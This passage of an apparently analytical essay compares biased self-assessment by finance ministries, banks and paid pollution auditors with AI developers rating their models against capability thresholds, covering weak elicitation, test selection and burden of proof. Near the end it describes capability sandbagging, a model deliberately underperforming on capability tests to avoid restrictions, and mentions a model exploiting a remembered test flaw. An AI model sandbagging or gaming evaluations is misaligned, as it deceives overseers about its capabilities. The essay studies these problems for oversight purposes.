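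Frankel and Schreger also could not test whether councils work better when the government has to use their forecasts, because they found no EU country with that legal obligation, though Beetsma and colleagues later described the Belgian and Dutch councils' forecasts as binding. Chilean law, by contrast, requires the government to use the forecasts of a panel of independent experts in its budget. The 2.7-point estimate therefore concerns how a government's own forecast changes when an independent one also exists.

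### Comparing the same country before and after

Following each country over time removes some of these problems. If Dutch governments have always been more careful than Greek ones, that difference exists both before and after a council starts work, so it cannot explain a change. Beetsma and colleagues took this approach with 27 EU countries, using forecasts that governments have sent to the European Commission since 1999. They adjusted for each country's usual error, for shocks that affected every country in a given year, and for the output gap, public debt and the strength of fiscal rules.

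They also tested bias and accuracy separately. For bias they used the ordinary forecast error, and for accuracy its absolute size. The results for a council that was active the year before, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | Change in optimism | Change in the size of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance before interest payments (points of GDP) | −0.74 (0.53) | −1.13 (0.60) |
| Economic growth (percentage points) | −0.34 (0.29) | +0.25 (0.43) |

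Only the improvement in the accuracy of budget forecasts is statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. The improvement is large, at about two-thirds of the average error. The estimated effect on budget optimism is a reduction, as expected, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 1.8 points to an increase of 0.3. When Beetsma and colleagues allowed two years for the council to have an effect, the estimated reduction in optimism was 0.64 points and just reached significance at the 10% level. They call their evidence "tentative", which seems right.

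Even with this design, some of the improvement attributed to councils may have happened anyway. Many governments created councils during or just after the crisis, when their recent forecasts had been badly wrong. Ireland's forecast errors were bound to shrink once it had finished rescuing its banks, with or without a council. Adjusting for each year does not account for the larger recovery in the countries that the crisis hit hardest. To help separate the effect of councils from this recovery, Beetsma and colleagues looked for a factor that influenced whether a country had a council but did not otherwise affect its forecasts, and they did not find one.

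In one respect, the newer councils are better evidence than the old ones. EU law gave governments little choice about creating them, and a council that a reluctant government had to create cannot simply be a sign of that government's honesty. Beetsma and colleagues tried to compare these councils with those that countries had created voluntarily, but the sample was too small to show a reliable difference.

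In the IMF study, a country's budget forecasts became more optimistic as its fiscal rules became more binding, an effect significant at the 1% level. This bears on whether obligations cause optimism, but it conflicts with Frankel and Schreger's finding that strong national rules go with less optimism in euro countries over the limit. The two studies measure rules differently, and the IMF study is somewhat more convincing on this point because it compares each country with its own past.

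Strong rules may also make a council less effective. In the IMF study, councils did less to reduce optimism about growth where rules were stronger, perhaps because a government with more to lose from an honest forecast is harder to restrain. But this result is significant only at the 10% level, and Beetsma and colleagues found no such pattern in budget forecasts.

The French case shows that before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead. Metz (2025), in *Cibles et prévisions budgétaires*, compared French forecasts before and after the High Council started work in 2013. On average, the government underestimated its deficit by 1.73 points of GDP before 2013 and by 1.11 points afterwards. Its average overestimate of growth fell from 0.57 to 0.30 points.

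The improvement in these averages could have begun before the council arrived, so Metz tested whether the level or trend of the errors changed when it did. Neither changed significantly for the deficit. For growth, one test found an overall change in the average error, but there was no significant jump in 2013. The clearest break was in forecasts of public spending, but it also appeared when Metz repeated the test with a false starting date of 2011, two years before the council existed. Something else had probably already begun to improve those forecasts.

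Metz also compared the government with forecasters that had no budget to defend. French governments overestimated growth one year ahead by 0.47 points on average. The OFCE, a French research institute, overestimated it by 0.25 points, and the private forecasters surveyed by the firm Consensus Economics by 0.15. So a third to a half of the government's optimism may have been a mistake that independent experts shared, and a council staffed by similar experts would probably not correct that part.

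### Comparing early and late adopters

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) has a stronger design and a much larger sample, with forecasts from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. It uses staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on countries having created councils in different years.

Suppose one country creates a council in 2011, and its average error falls from 2.0 points to 1.2 over the next few years. In another country that has no council yet, the average error falls from 1.8 to 1.5 over the same period. The first country improved by 0.8 points and the second by 0.3. If the first would have improved as much as the second without the council, the council reduced its error by the remaining 0.5 points. Repeating this comparison for every country that adopts a council, and for each year after adoption, also shows how long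 the effect takes to appear.

Metz and colleagues found that councils reduced errors in forecasts of economic growth, government revenue and government spending, by amounts they describe as economically meaningful. Growth forecasts improved within two years, while revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to improve. The results held with other methods of identifying the effect and other measures of accuracy.

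They interpret the delay as a sign that a council's influence depends on its reputation. A minister has little to fear from a new council with no record, but more to fear from one that has been right several times. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the ministry's forecasters gradually improved their methods because a competent outsider kept asking about them. Accuracy would then improve even if nobody had been deliberately biasing the forecasts.

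The finding is about accuracy, which can improve while bias stays the same, so it is only indirect evidence that councils make forecasts less optimistic.

Some of the countries in the sample may have had little optimistic bias for a council to reduce. *Authorities' Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America*, by Hadzivaskov, Ricci and colleagues, covers six economies between 2000 and 2018 and finds no general optimism about the budget balance in most of them. Errors in revenue forecasts can also offset errors in spending forecasts. French governments, for example, tended to underestimate both. Better forecasts of each would therefore not necessarily make the deficit forecast less biased.

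The method's main assumption is that countries with and without a new council would otherwise have followed similar paths. A country that creates a council after a fiscal crisis may recover faster than one that had no crisis, and the method would count that recovery as an effect of the council. The long delay before revenue and spending forecasts improved makes this explanation less likely, because a rebound from the crisis should appear sooner. But the data end in 2019, so the evidence on what happens after four or five years comes only from councils that began work by about 2015.

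### How an outside forecaster can inherit the bias

All of this depends on the independent forecast being unbiased, but forecasters outside the government have made some of the same errors. *Fiscal Forecast Errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2012; published as an article in 2013) compared budget forecasts by governments, the European Commission and the OECD for 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2007.

On average, all three sets of forecasts were slightly too cautious in these years. In election years, however, governments' forecasts became more optimistic by 0.67 points of GDP, the Commission's by 0.37 and the OECD's by 0.40, even though neither organisation stands for election. After adjusting for other influences, Merola and Pérez found no significant difference in overall bias between governments and the two organisations, although governments were more optimistic in good economic times.

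The outsiders' errors of about 0.4 points could come from unplanned spending before elections, which an honest forecaster would also fail to predict. Such spending is less likely to explain the further 0.3 points of error in governments' own forecasts, so that gap is better evidence that governments skew their forecasts for political reasons.

Merola and Pérez suggest that outsiders' forecasts also pick up some of the government's bias because outsiders need its information. A ministry knows how much tax it has collected this month, what its regional governments are spending and which measures it is about to announce. Outsiders learn much of this late or only from the ministry. Merola and Pérez's accuracy figures show that the ministry's advantage grows during the year. For forecasts made in spring for the same year, the typical error was 1.25 points for governments and 1.06 for both the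 Commission and the OECD. By autumn, governments had caught up, with a typical error of 0.67, compared with 0.68 for the Commission and 0.74 for the OECD.

In their model, a ministry's published forecast combines private information with a political bias, and an outsider sees only the total. An outsider that ignores the ministry's forecast avoids the bias but makes larger errors because it lacks the private information. If it moves its own forecast towards the ministry's, it takes on both the information and the bias.

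In a simplified example, the ministry privately expects a deficit of 3.5% but publishes 2.9%, a bias of 0.6 points. An outside forecaster using public data is right on average but typically misses the ministry's private estimate by 0.8 points. If the outsider averages its own forecast with the ministry's, it halves its random error to 0.4 points but takes on half the bias, 0.3 points. Its typical overall error falls to 0.5 points, the square root of 0.4² + 0.3². The outsider is now more accurate but also biased, and if people judge it on accuracy, it has an incentive to keep averaging.

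An outsider that knew the ministry always took 0.6 points off the deficit could simply add them back. The difficulty arises when the bias varies, because the outsider cannot tell whether an unusually low deficit forecast comes from good news or from politics. Merola and Pérez work out what an agency should do if it could penalise a government for departing from a forecast that uses only public information. The agency should push the government's published forecast towards a weighted average, with this weight on the public-information forecast:

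variance of the political bias ÷ (variance of the political bias + variance of the error from missing private information)

If the political bias typically varies by 0.3 points and the missing information by 0.6, the weight on public information is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.36), or 0.2. The agency should then mostly leave the government's forecast alone, because the private information in it improves accuracy more than the bias reduces it. If the numbers are reversed, the weight is 0.8 and the agency should mostly insist on public information.

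Gilbert and de Jong found that the Commission's forecasts were optimistic for euro countries with reason to expect a breach of the deficit limit. The Commission may have inherited this bias from the national officials who inform it, since they have a reason to make the deficit look smaller. But the Commission also helps to enforce the limit, and forecasting a breach can start a dispute with a member state, so it may have had its own reasons to be optimistic.

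Social pressure can bias a forecast, just as missing information can. Merola and Pérez note that governments are shareholders in the international organisations that assess them, often see the forecasts in advance and can discuss them with the staff. The organisations usually have to explain a large departure from the government's number, but not agreement with it. A national council may have better access to the ministry's records than the Commission or the OECD, and so less need to rely on the ministry's conclusions. But if the ministry chooses which records the council receives, the council's forecast can still be too optimistic, even when everyone who works on it is honest.

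## Do private firms understate risk when they grade themselves against a legal limit?

AI developers are companies, so other companies may be a better guide to their behaviour than finance ministries. Banks are the best-studied example. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Riskier loans require more capital. Since 2007, the international Basel II rules have let large banks estimate that risk with their own models, so a bank that rates its borrowers as safer needs less capital.

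The main estimate is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within the next year. At a probability of 0.38%, the median for the German company loans discussed below, a bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending. At 0.49% it needs €5.85.

### Loans that defaulted more often than banks predicted

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults between 2008 and 2012. The 45 banks that chose new rules tying capital requirements to their own estimates moved their loans to these rules gradually, because supervisors first had to approve the models for each portfolio. In the meantime, the banks reported default probabilities for loans under both the old and new rules, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans under the new rules.

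In 2008, the average reported probability of default for loans still under the old rules was 2.65%, and 2.57% of them defaulted. For loans under the new rules, the average was 1.53%, and 3.05% defaulted. The recession Germany was entering cannot explain the difference, because both groups of loans went through it. Banks kept underestimating defaults under the new rules every year to 2012.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two or more of these banks. A default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of a firm's loans, so the banks were estimating the same event. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. But banks had an extra reason to be accurate about the remaining loans, because supervisors were still deciding whether to approve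 the models used for them. Part of the gap may therefore reflect unusually careful estimates before approval.

Banks with less capital understated risk more, reporting lower probabilities of default than other banks that rated the same firm in the same year. Among the best-capitalised banks, with capital ratios above 16.7%, the understatement disappeared. Behn and colleagues measured capital with a regulatory ratio that rises when a bank reports less risk, so a bank that understates its risk looks better capitalised than it is. That should have made the pattern harder to find, so the result is more convincing.

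The understatement was also greatest for borrowers that banks rated as very safe, where slightly lowering the risk estimate saves the most capital. In the safest-rated quarter of loans, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the riskiest-rated quarter, defaults were only 1.2 times as frequent as reported. But sorting loans by reported risk exaggerates this contrast, because honest underestimates also put loans in the safest group. When Behn and colleagues sorted firms by their average rating across banks at the start of the period, the understatement was only about 7% larger for relatively safe firms than for relatively risky ones.

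By one rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the rules had used actual default rates for these loans.

### Did the banks know?

A bank's interest rates come close to revealing its private estimate of risk, whereas the fiscal studies had no private forecasts to compare with the published ones. A bank that expects more defaults should charge more, and supervisors did not see the rates. Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, and found that banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the new rules and 7.9% on the others. The difference also held for loans to the same firm in the same year. Banks therefore charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew the risk.

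Bias could also have arisen without anyone intending it. Suppose five banks make honest but imperfect estimates of a firm's risk. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and will often win the business. Only its estimate then enters the records. The timing of the bias fits this explanation. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its reported risk did not change significantly. The understatement was larger for loans granted in the year after the reform than for those granted in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. But the timing would also fit if loan officers left unfavourable impressions of new clients out of the ratings. Behn and colleagues do not suggest outright fraud, but they think the interest rates indicate that banks were aware of the bias.

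Supervisors had approved all of these models, and the banks had to check them against actual defaults each year. But understatement is hard to detect in a single portfolio. If a bank reports a default probability of 0.5% for 100 loans and the true figure is 1%, then, assuming defaults are independent, it will see no defaults in about 37% of years. With 10,000 loans, it would expect 100 defaults instead of 50, a difference that is much easier to detect. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because they had nearly 300,000 yearly observations from all 45 banks.

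They also doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by building the models themselves, because banks would shift their lending toward loans those models rated as low-risk. In 2017 regulators agreed to limit the effect of the banks' estimates instead. The revised rules set a minimum default probability and restrict how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the standard one.

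### Trading losses that exceeded the bank's own estimate

Banks also need capital for the securities they trade, and the amount depends partly on a bank's own estimate of its possible losses. This estimate, called value-at-risk, is the daily loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, but its losses should still exceed that figure on about one day in a hundred. If they exceed it much more often, this suggests that the bank has understated its risk, however much risk it takes.

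Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these excess losses at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank that estimates its risk accurately should have about 0.63 per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54, so they were not too optimistic overall. They were very cautious before the financial crisis, averaging 0.09 per quarter, but the average was 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

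In the quarter after a bank's equity (its shareholders' capital as a share of its assets) fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more excess losses. This result compares each bank with its own average and adjusts for anything that affected all banks in that quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its trading risk by about 20%. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, after a fall in the bank's share price, and when the whole banking system was under stress. Raising new capital is especially difficult in the last two situations.

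A bank that understates its risk saves capital immediately, while the penalty comes later, if at all. Regulators raise the capital requirement only after losses exceed the bank's estimate five or more times in a year. By then the bank may have recovered, or calm markets may have hidden the understatement.

As with the euro countries, a crisis that hit some banks harder than others could produce a similar pattern without deliberate understatement, by reducing those banks' equity and making their models inaccurate at the same time. Begley and colleagues used the penalty threshold to separate the two explanations. They argue that a bank that has already reached the threshold has less to lose from further excess losses than a bank still below it, although its model is probably about as good. Banks at or just over the threshold averaged 2.38 excess losses in the next quarter, compared with 0.28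 for those below it.

This test is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Only 24 of the 445 observations are at or just over the threshold, and a bank whose model has recently failed several times may simply have a worse model. The incentive is also less clear than Begley and colleagues suggest, since the capital requirement keeps rising until a bank reaches ten excess losses in a year. Their main result, the link with low equity, is better evidence.

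A bank can understate its trading risk without reporting a false number, because the rules let it choose the method. For example, it can decide how many years of past prices to use, and a period of calm markets will make its securities look safer. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on such choices and found that banks with low equity tend to choose less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible, which makes the understatement hard to prove at any one bank.

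### Banks that disagree about the same borrower

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared the risk estimates that American banks reported to regulators for syndicated loans, which are large corporate loans shared by a group of banks. Among banks sharing the same loan, those with less capital reported lower risk, and this also held when each bank was compared with itself over time. The effect was larger for loans that were big, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. In the working-paper version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, they found that estimates of the probability of default could differ by up to one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

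Plosser and Santos detected the understatement by comparing banks' estimates with one another, not from defaults or losses, and used loan prices as a further check. The estimates of poorly capitalised banks explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that those estimates left out information lenders used when setting terms. Comparing banks' estimates can show that one bank reports less risk than another, but it would show nothing if every bank understated a borrower's risk by the same amount.

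Banks can disagree about risk without being biased. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large American banks gave substantially different estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the rest. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues link such differences to banks' models and private information as well as to their incentives. The link between low estimates and low capital is therefore better evidence of bias than disagreement alone.

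### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

An obvious remedy is to have an outsider make the assessment. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different arrangement at 473 factories.

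About half of the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers chose auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the existing system, the auditors' reports were unreliable. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements at the same plants showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at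 a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the plants discharged less into water. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also high.

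The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under 1.5 times. Accurate reports seem to have changed the plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

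The experiment cannot show which part of the arrangement worked. Random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the repeat measurements all began together. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but the 80% figure comes from the final months of the second year, when the bonus was also in place. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the new-system plants when the bonus began and not at the others, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. But every plant under the new system got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

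Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if some of their measurements were repeated. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could collect the higher fee without doing more work. Two years may be too short to tell whether the improvement would last, since auditors or plants might eventually learn to collude with the people who repeat the measurements.

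### What the company evidence adds

The German and Gujarati studies come closer than the fiscal ones to isolating the effect of the incentive, because the incentive changed while the borrower or the audit firm stayed the same. They make it more likely that obligations themselves distort self-assessments. In the bank studies, the distortion was largest at banks for which an honest estimate would have been most expensive, so an average across all banks and years can miss it entirely, as happened with the trading figures.

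Outside review did not reliably stop firms from understating risk. Gujarat's auditors were legally separate from the plants and could lose their licences for false reports, but they depended on the plants for work. German supervisors did not depend on the banks in that way, but they still approved models that understated risk.

In each case, researchers had to compare the firm's own report with other evidence. Defaults revealed the understatement within a year and trading losses within days, without anyone arranging a test. Detecting understated pollution required a second visit with measuring equipment, and checking a developer's report of an AI model's capabilities would likewise require a separate test.

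## Does an AI developer face the same pressure as a finance ministry?

A developer that places its own model below a capability threshold avoids a cost, much as a finance ministry does when it forecasts a deficit below 3% of GDP. Whether the developer gains overall depends on what it risks and gives up by doing so. Let K be the cost of the obligation, L the loss if someone shows that the rating was too low, p the chance of that happening, and B the benefit of a reputation for having more capable models, which a low rating sacrifices. Underestimation pays when

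K > pL + B

Suppose K is 100, L is 500 and B is zero. The developer breaks even when the chance of discovery is 20%. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is 50 and the developer gains by underestimating. At 30% the expected penalty is 150, so the developer does better with an honest rating.

These numbers are only illustrative, but each term has a real counterpart. K includes late launches, computing power used for monitoring, and delayed research. Liu (2026), in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* ("Too powerful to release?"), reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said in November 2026 that new safety requirements might slow the company's releases, and that Anthropic had recently postponed a model's pre-training (the main first stage of training) to strengthen safeguards. For p to be high, outsiders must test the model well or insiders must talk. Some insiders do talk. More than two dozen sources spoke to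 Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

A developer that is caught may also have to meet the obligation it avoided. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI agents that justify their actions to an auditor, uses a similar inequality in which detection removes the gain from misreporting. With that change, underestimation benefits the developer only when (1 − p)K > pL + B, and the break-even chance of detection falls from 20% to about 17%. But if the developer is caught a year after launch, it has already kept most of the gain, so the simpler inequality is probably more accurate.

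Nobody at the company has to make this calculation consciously. A manager who approves two weeks of testing instead of six, with a launch date approaching, may expect another four weeks of testing to turn up nothing. A manager who believes that has little fear of the penalty, like a minister who believes an optimistic forecast.

### Who has raised the concern

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) raises the concern that a risk threshold, which directly limits the probability and severity of harm, gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Setting the limit in advance stops the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But risk estimates are subjective enough for a company to get the answer it wants and still appear rigorous. The paper describes the results of capability tests as much less uncertain, which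 should leave less room for this at a capability threshold. That advantage shrinks when the company makes the final decision by overall judgement, as OpenAI does.

Many experts share the concern. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society in September and October 2024. Respondents rated statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies may "(intentionally or unintentionally) downplay the risks" of their systems to stay below risk thresholds averaged 1.44. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest agreement among all 98 statements.

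The survey shows that the concern is widespread, but it isn't evidence that companies act this way. Someone can agree that companies "may" downplay risks while thinking that they rarely do. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the two sources are not fully independent. Private-sector participants agreed less than others that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (an average of 0.67, compared with 1.46).

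### What the inequality predicts

A large understatement is easier to discover than a small one. If each point of understatement adds two percentage points to the chance of discovery and L is 500, each point adds 10 to the developer's expected penalty. The developer would then understate a model's rating by up to 10 points to avoid a K of 100. The table shows which ratings would be in the developer's interest if the threshold were 50 and the same penalty applied to overstatement.

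| K | B | What pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Rating models that are truly between 50 and 60 just below 50 |
| 200 | 0 | Rating models that are truly between 50 and 70 just below 50 |
| 100 | 40 | Rating models that are truly between 50 and 56 just below 50 |
| 100 | 150 | Rating models that are truly between 45 and 50 as having reached 50 |

Reported results should therefore cluster just below the threshold, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did. The bias should grow with K, so it should be larger when crossing the threshold halts development than when it requires a few extra controls. It should shrink far from the threshold, because a model that scores 30 already avoids the obligation and one that scores 90 is too capable to pass as below the threshold. If B is larger than K, the bias should reverse, with developers exaggerating their models' capabilities.

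K also depends on what the developer has already built. The first model to cross a threshold requires new safeguards, while later models can reuse them at a lower cost. The pressure should therefore be strongest for the first model and weaker for later ones in the same category.

Clustering could also have an innocent cause. A developer might remove virology papers from the training data so that its model really stays below a biological threshold, which is a response the threshold should encourage. Only a separate test could show whether the model is below the threshold or the developer has underrated a dangerous model.

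### How a rating comes out too low

The simplest route is weak elicitation. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe it mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that a model demonstrates in tests as the estimate. In their model, tests can miss a capability but never find one that isn't there, so the estimate is never too high. How far it falls short depends on the tests' sensitivity, r. If r is the same at every level, the average shortfall is 1/r, and the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is

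1 − exp(−r × distance above the threshold)

If a model is at 52 and the threshold is 50, tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 come out two points too low on average and detect the crossing 63% of the time. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.2 come out five points too low on average and detect it 33% of the time. At that sensitivity, a model would have to be 11.5 points over the threshold for the tests to have a 90% chance of detecting the crossing.

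A developer influences r whenever it sets a testing budget, so a high K can lower a rating without anyone altering a result. Bova and colleagues identify competition between developers as one cause of poor testing. Tests do persistently miss capabilities, though their assumption that tests never overstate one is too strong, since Astra once got credit for exploiting a flaw that it had remembered. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that evaluations at the time very probably fell short. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* adds that companies share too little for outsiders to tell how much they underestimate capabilities, which also keeps p low.

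Developers also choose which tests to run and when. A model's failure on a test task helps rule out a dangerous capability only if an attacker would need the same ability, and an attacker may find another way. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most companies report results from either before or after they add safeguards, but not both. A test with safeguards in place partly measures how often the model refuses, so a low score is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

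Averaging can hide a dangerous capability too. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule based on test results can exclude every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if a random mixture of failing models also fails. Rules with separate limits for several tests often don't meet this condition. Suppose a model fails if its average score exceeds 50 in either biology or cybersecurity. One model scores 80 in biology and 10 in cybersecurity, and another scores 10 and 80, so both fail. A company that answered each query with one of the two at random would average 45 on both tests and pass, although an attacker could reach the model more dangerous for their purpose within a few tries. Recording a system's best performance instead of its average avoids this problem.

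Stopping early can have a large effect. If a test is right on average, with a standard error of 5 points, a model whose true score is 52 will score below 50 about 34% of the time. If the developer accepts any score below 50 but repeats the test after a higher one, up to three attempts in total, that chance rises to about 72%, assuming the errors are independent. This happens even though no measurement was falsified.

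People can interpret the same test results differently. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that worried readers notice that a model did something dangerous, while unworried readers notice that testers prompted it to. Both interpretations can be reasonable. If the people weighing the evidence also want to launch the model, they may favour the reassuring interpretation each time, and several such small choices can keep the model classified below a threshold.

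Finally, the model itself may underperform. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) defines capability sandbagging as intentionally underperforming on capability tests to avoid restrictions. Possible signs include correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer, and worse performance on benchmarks than in real use.

A developer's incentives affect how hard it looks for sandbagging, though they don't cause the sandbagging itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that prompting a version of the model that rarely refuses is convenient, because one such model can serve for many tests. Training the model further on each dangerous task takes more work but may bring out abilities that prompting misses. A developer that welcomes a low score has little reason to do that work.

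### Who has to prove what

Even if its tests are unbiased and it reads the results fairly, a developer can miss that a model has crossed a threshold because of where the burden of proof lies. In the earlier example, the threshold is 50, the model is at 52 and the standard error is 5.

Suppose the obligation applies only when the developer is 95% confident, on a one-sided test, that the model has crossed the threshold. That requires a score above 50 + 1.645 × 5, or 58.2, so the developer would miss the crossing about 89% of the time for a model at 52. If the obligation instead applies unless the developer is 95% confident that the model is *below* the threshold, the developer avoids it only with a score under 41.8. A model at 52 scores that low about 2% of the time.

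The table shows how often the obligation would apply to models at other levels:

| True level | If the developer must prove a crossing | If the developer must rule one out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (below threshold) | 0.01% | 36% |
| 45 (below threshold) | 0.4% | 74% |
| 52 (above threshold) | 11% | 98% |
| 60 (above threshold) | 64% | over 99.9% |

Requiring developers to rule out a crossing catches nearly every dangerous model, but it also burdens many models below the threshold. At a level of 45, about three in four models would face an unnecessary obligation. Which mistake is worse depends on the harm a missed crossing could cause and what the safeguards cost.

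The burden of proof also affects whether developers benefit from careful testing. If they must prove that a model has crossed the threshold before the obligation applies, imprecise tests help them avoid it. Doubling the standard error to 10 reduces the chance that the obligation applies to a model at 60 from 64% to 26%. If they must instead rule out a crossing, precise tests help them. Halving the standard error to 2.5 reduces the chance that a model at 40 faces the obligation from 36% to about 1%. Developers that want to avoid unnecessary obligations would then have a reason to pay for better tests, although they would also gain more from tests biased towards low scores.

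Singh and colleagues note that regulators usually have to prove non-compliance, although providers know far more about their own systems. Developers can apply a stricter standard voluntarily, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

### How far the fiscal comparison goes

Developers and finance ministries both assess themselves against limits they have strong reasons to avoid crossing, and both rely on experts whose judgement outsiders can't easily fault. A growth forecast of 1.8% may be as defensible as one of 1.5%, and a committee can reasonably treat mixed test results as falling short of a threshold. The evidence from budgets and banks gives reason to expect some bias from developers, particularly when an honest result would have serious consequences for them. But it is a poor guide to the size of that bias, because developers' circumstances differ in several ways.

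The most important difference is that a deficit forecast can eventually be checked against the actual deficit, while a capability rating may never be checked against an outcome. If a model is never used in an attack, that may be because it was incapable, because its safeguards worked, or because nobody tried. A low rating can therefore go unchallenged for as long as the model is in use, which keeps p low. L may also be low. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. A catastrophe traced to a model could ruin its developer, but a company cannot lose more than it has, so L may still be smaller than the harm.

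A model's capabilities can also rise after the developer has rated it. A deficit forecast for 2027 covers a single year, which ends, but users can keep giving a released model better tools. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that a claim that a model lacks a capability must allow for tools and further training. Suppose a developer correctly rates a model at 48 in March, and new tools raise it to 51 by September. An outsider who tests it in September will find it over the threshold, but this doesn't show that the March rating was wrong. A developer that did underestimate the model in March could also attribute the difference to new tools, so later tests are weaker evidence of underestimation than a published deficit figure is.

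A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival, a risk that a finance ministry doesn't face when it publishes an honest forecast. Tech Brew reported that AI companies were competing fiercely for customers in 2026 while many prepared to sell shares to the public. Competition can also weaken the obligation itself. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and critics cited by Fortune (2025) objected to this provision. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk from rivals' expected models as part of the background risk, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

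But competition doesn't always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates. Tsoy's analysis doesn't include capability thresholds, but it suggests that pressure from customers may only partly offset a developer's reasons to underestimate dangerous capabilities. Rivals might also test one another's released models, which would raise p.

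Unlike a finance ministry, a developer may benefit from a result that triggers an obligation. No government gains prestige from forecasting an excessive deficit. Striking capability findings, however, help developers, Leicht argues, and developers can promote them by emphasising them in their safety documents. Critics cited in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* similarly say that warnings about danger make AI companies seem more valuable and powerful. Liu reports that some members of the public see such warnings as marketing.

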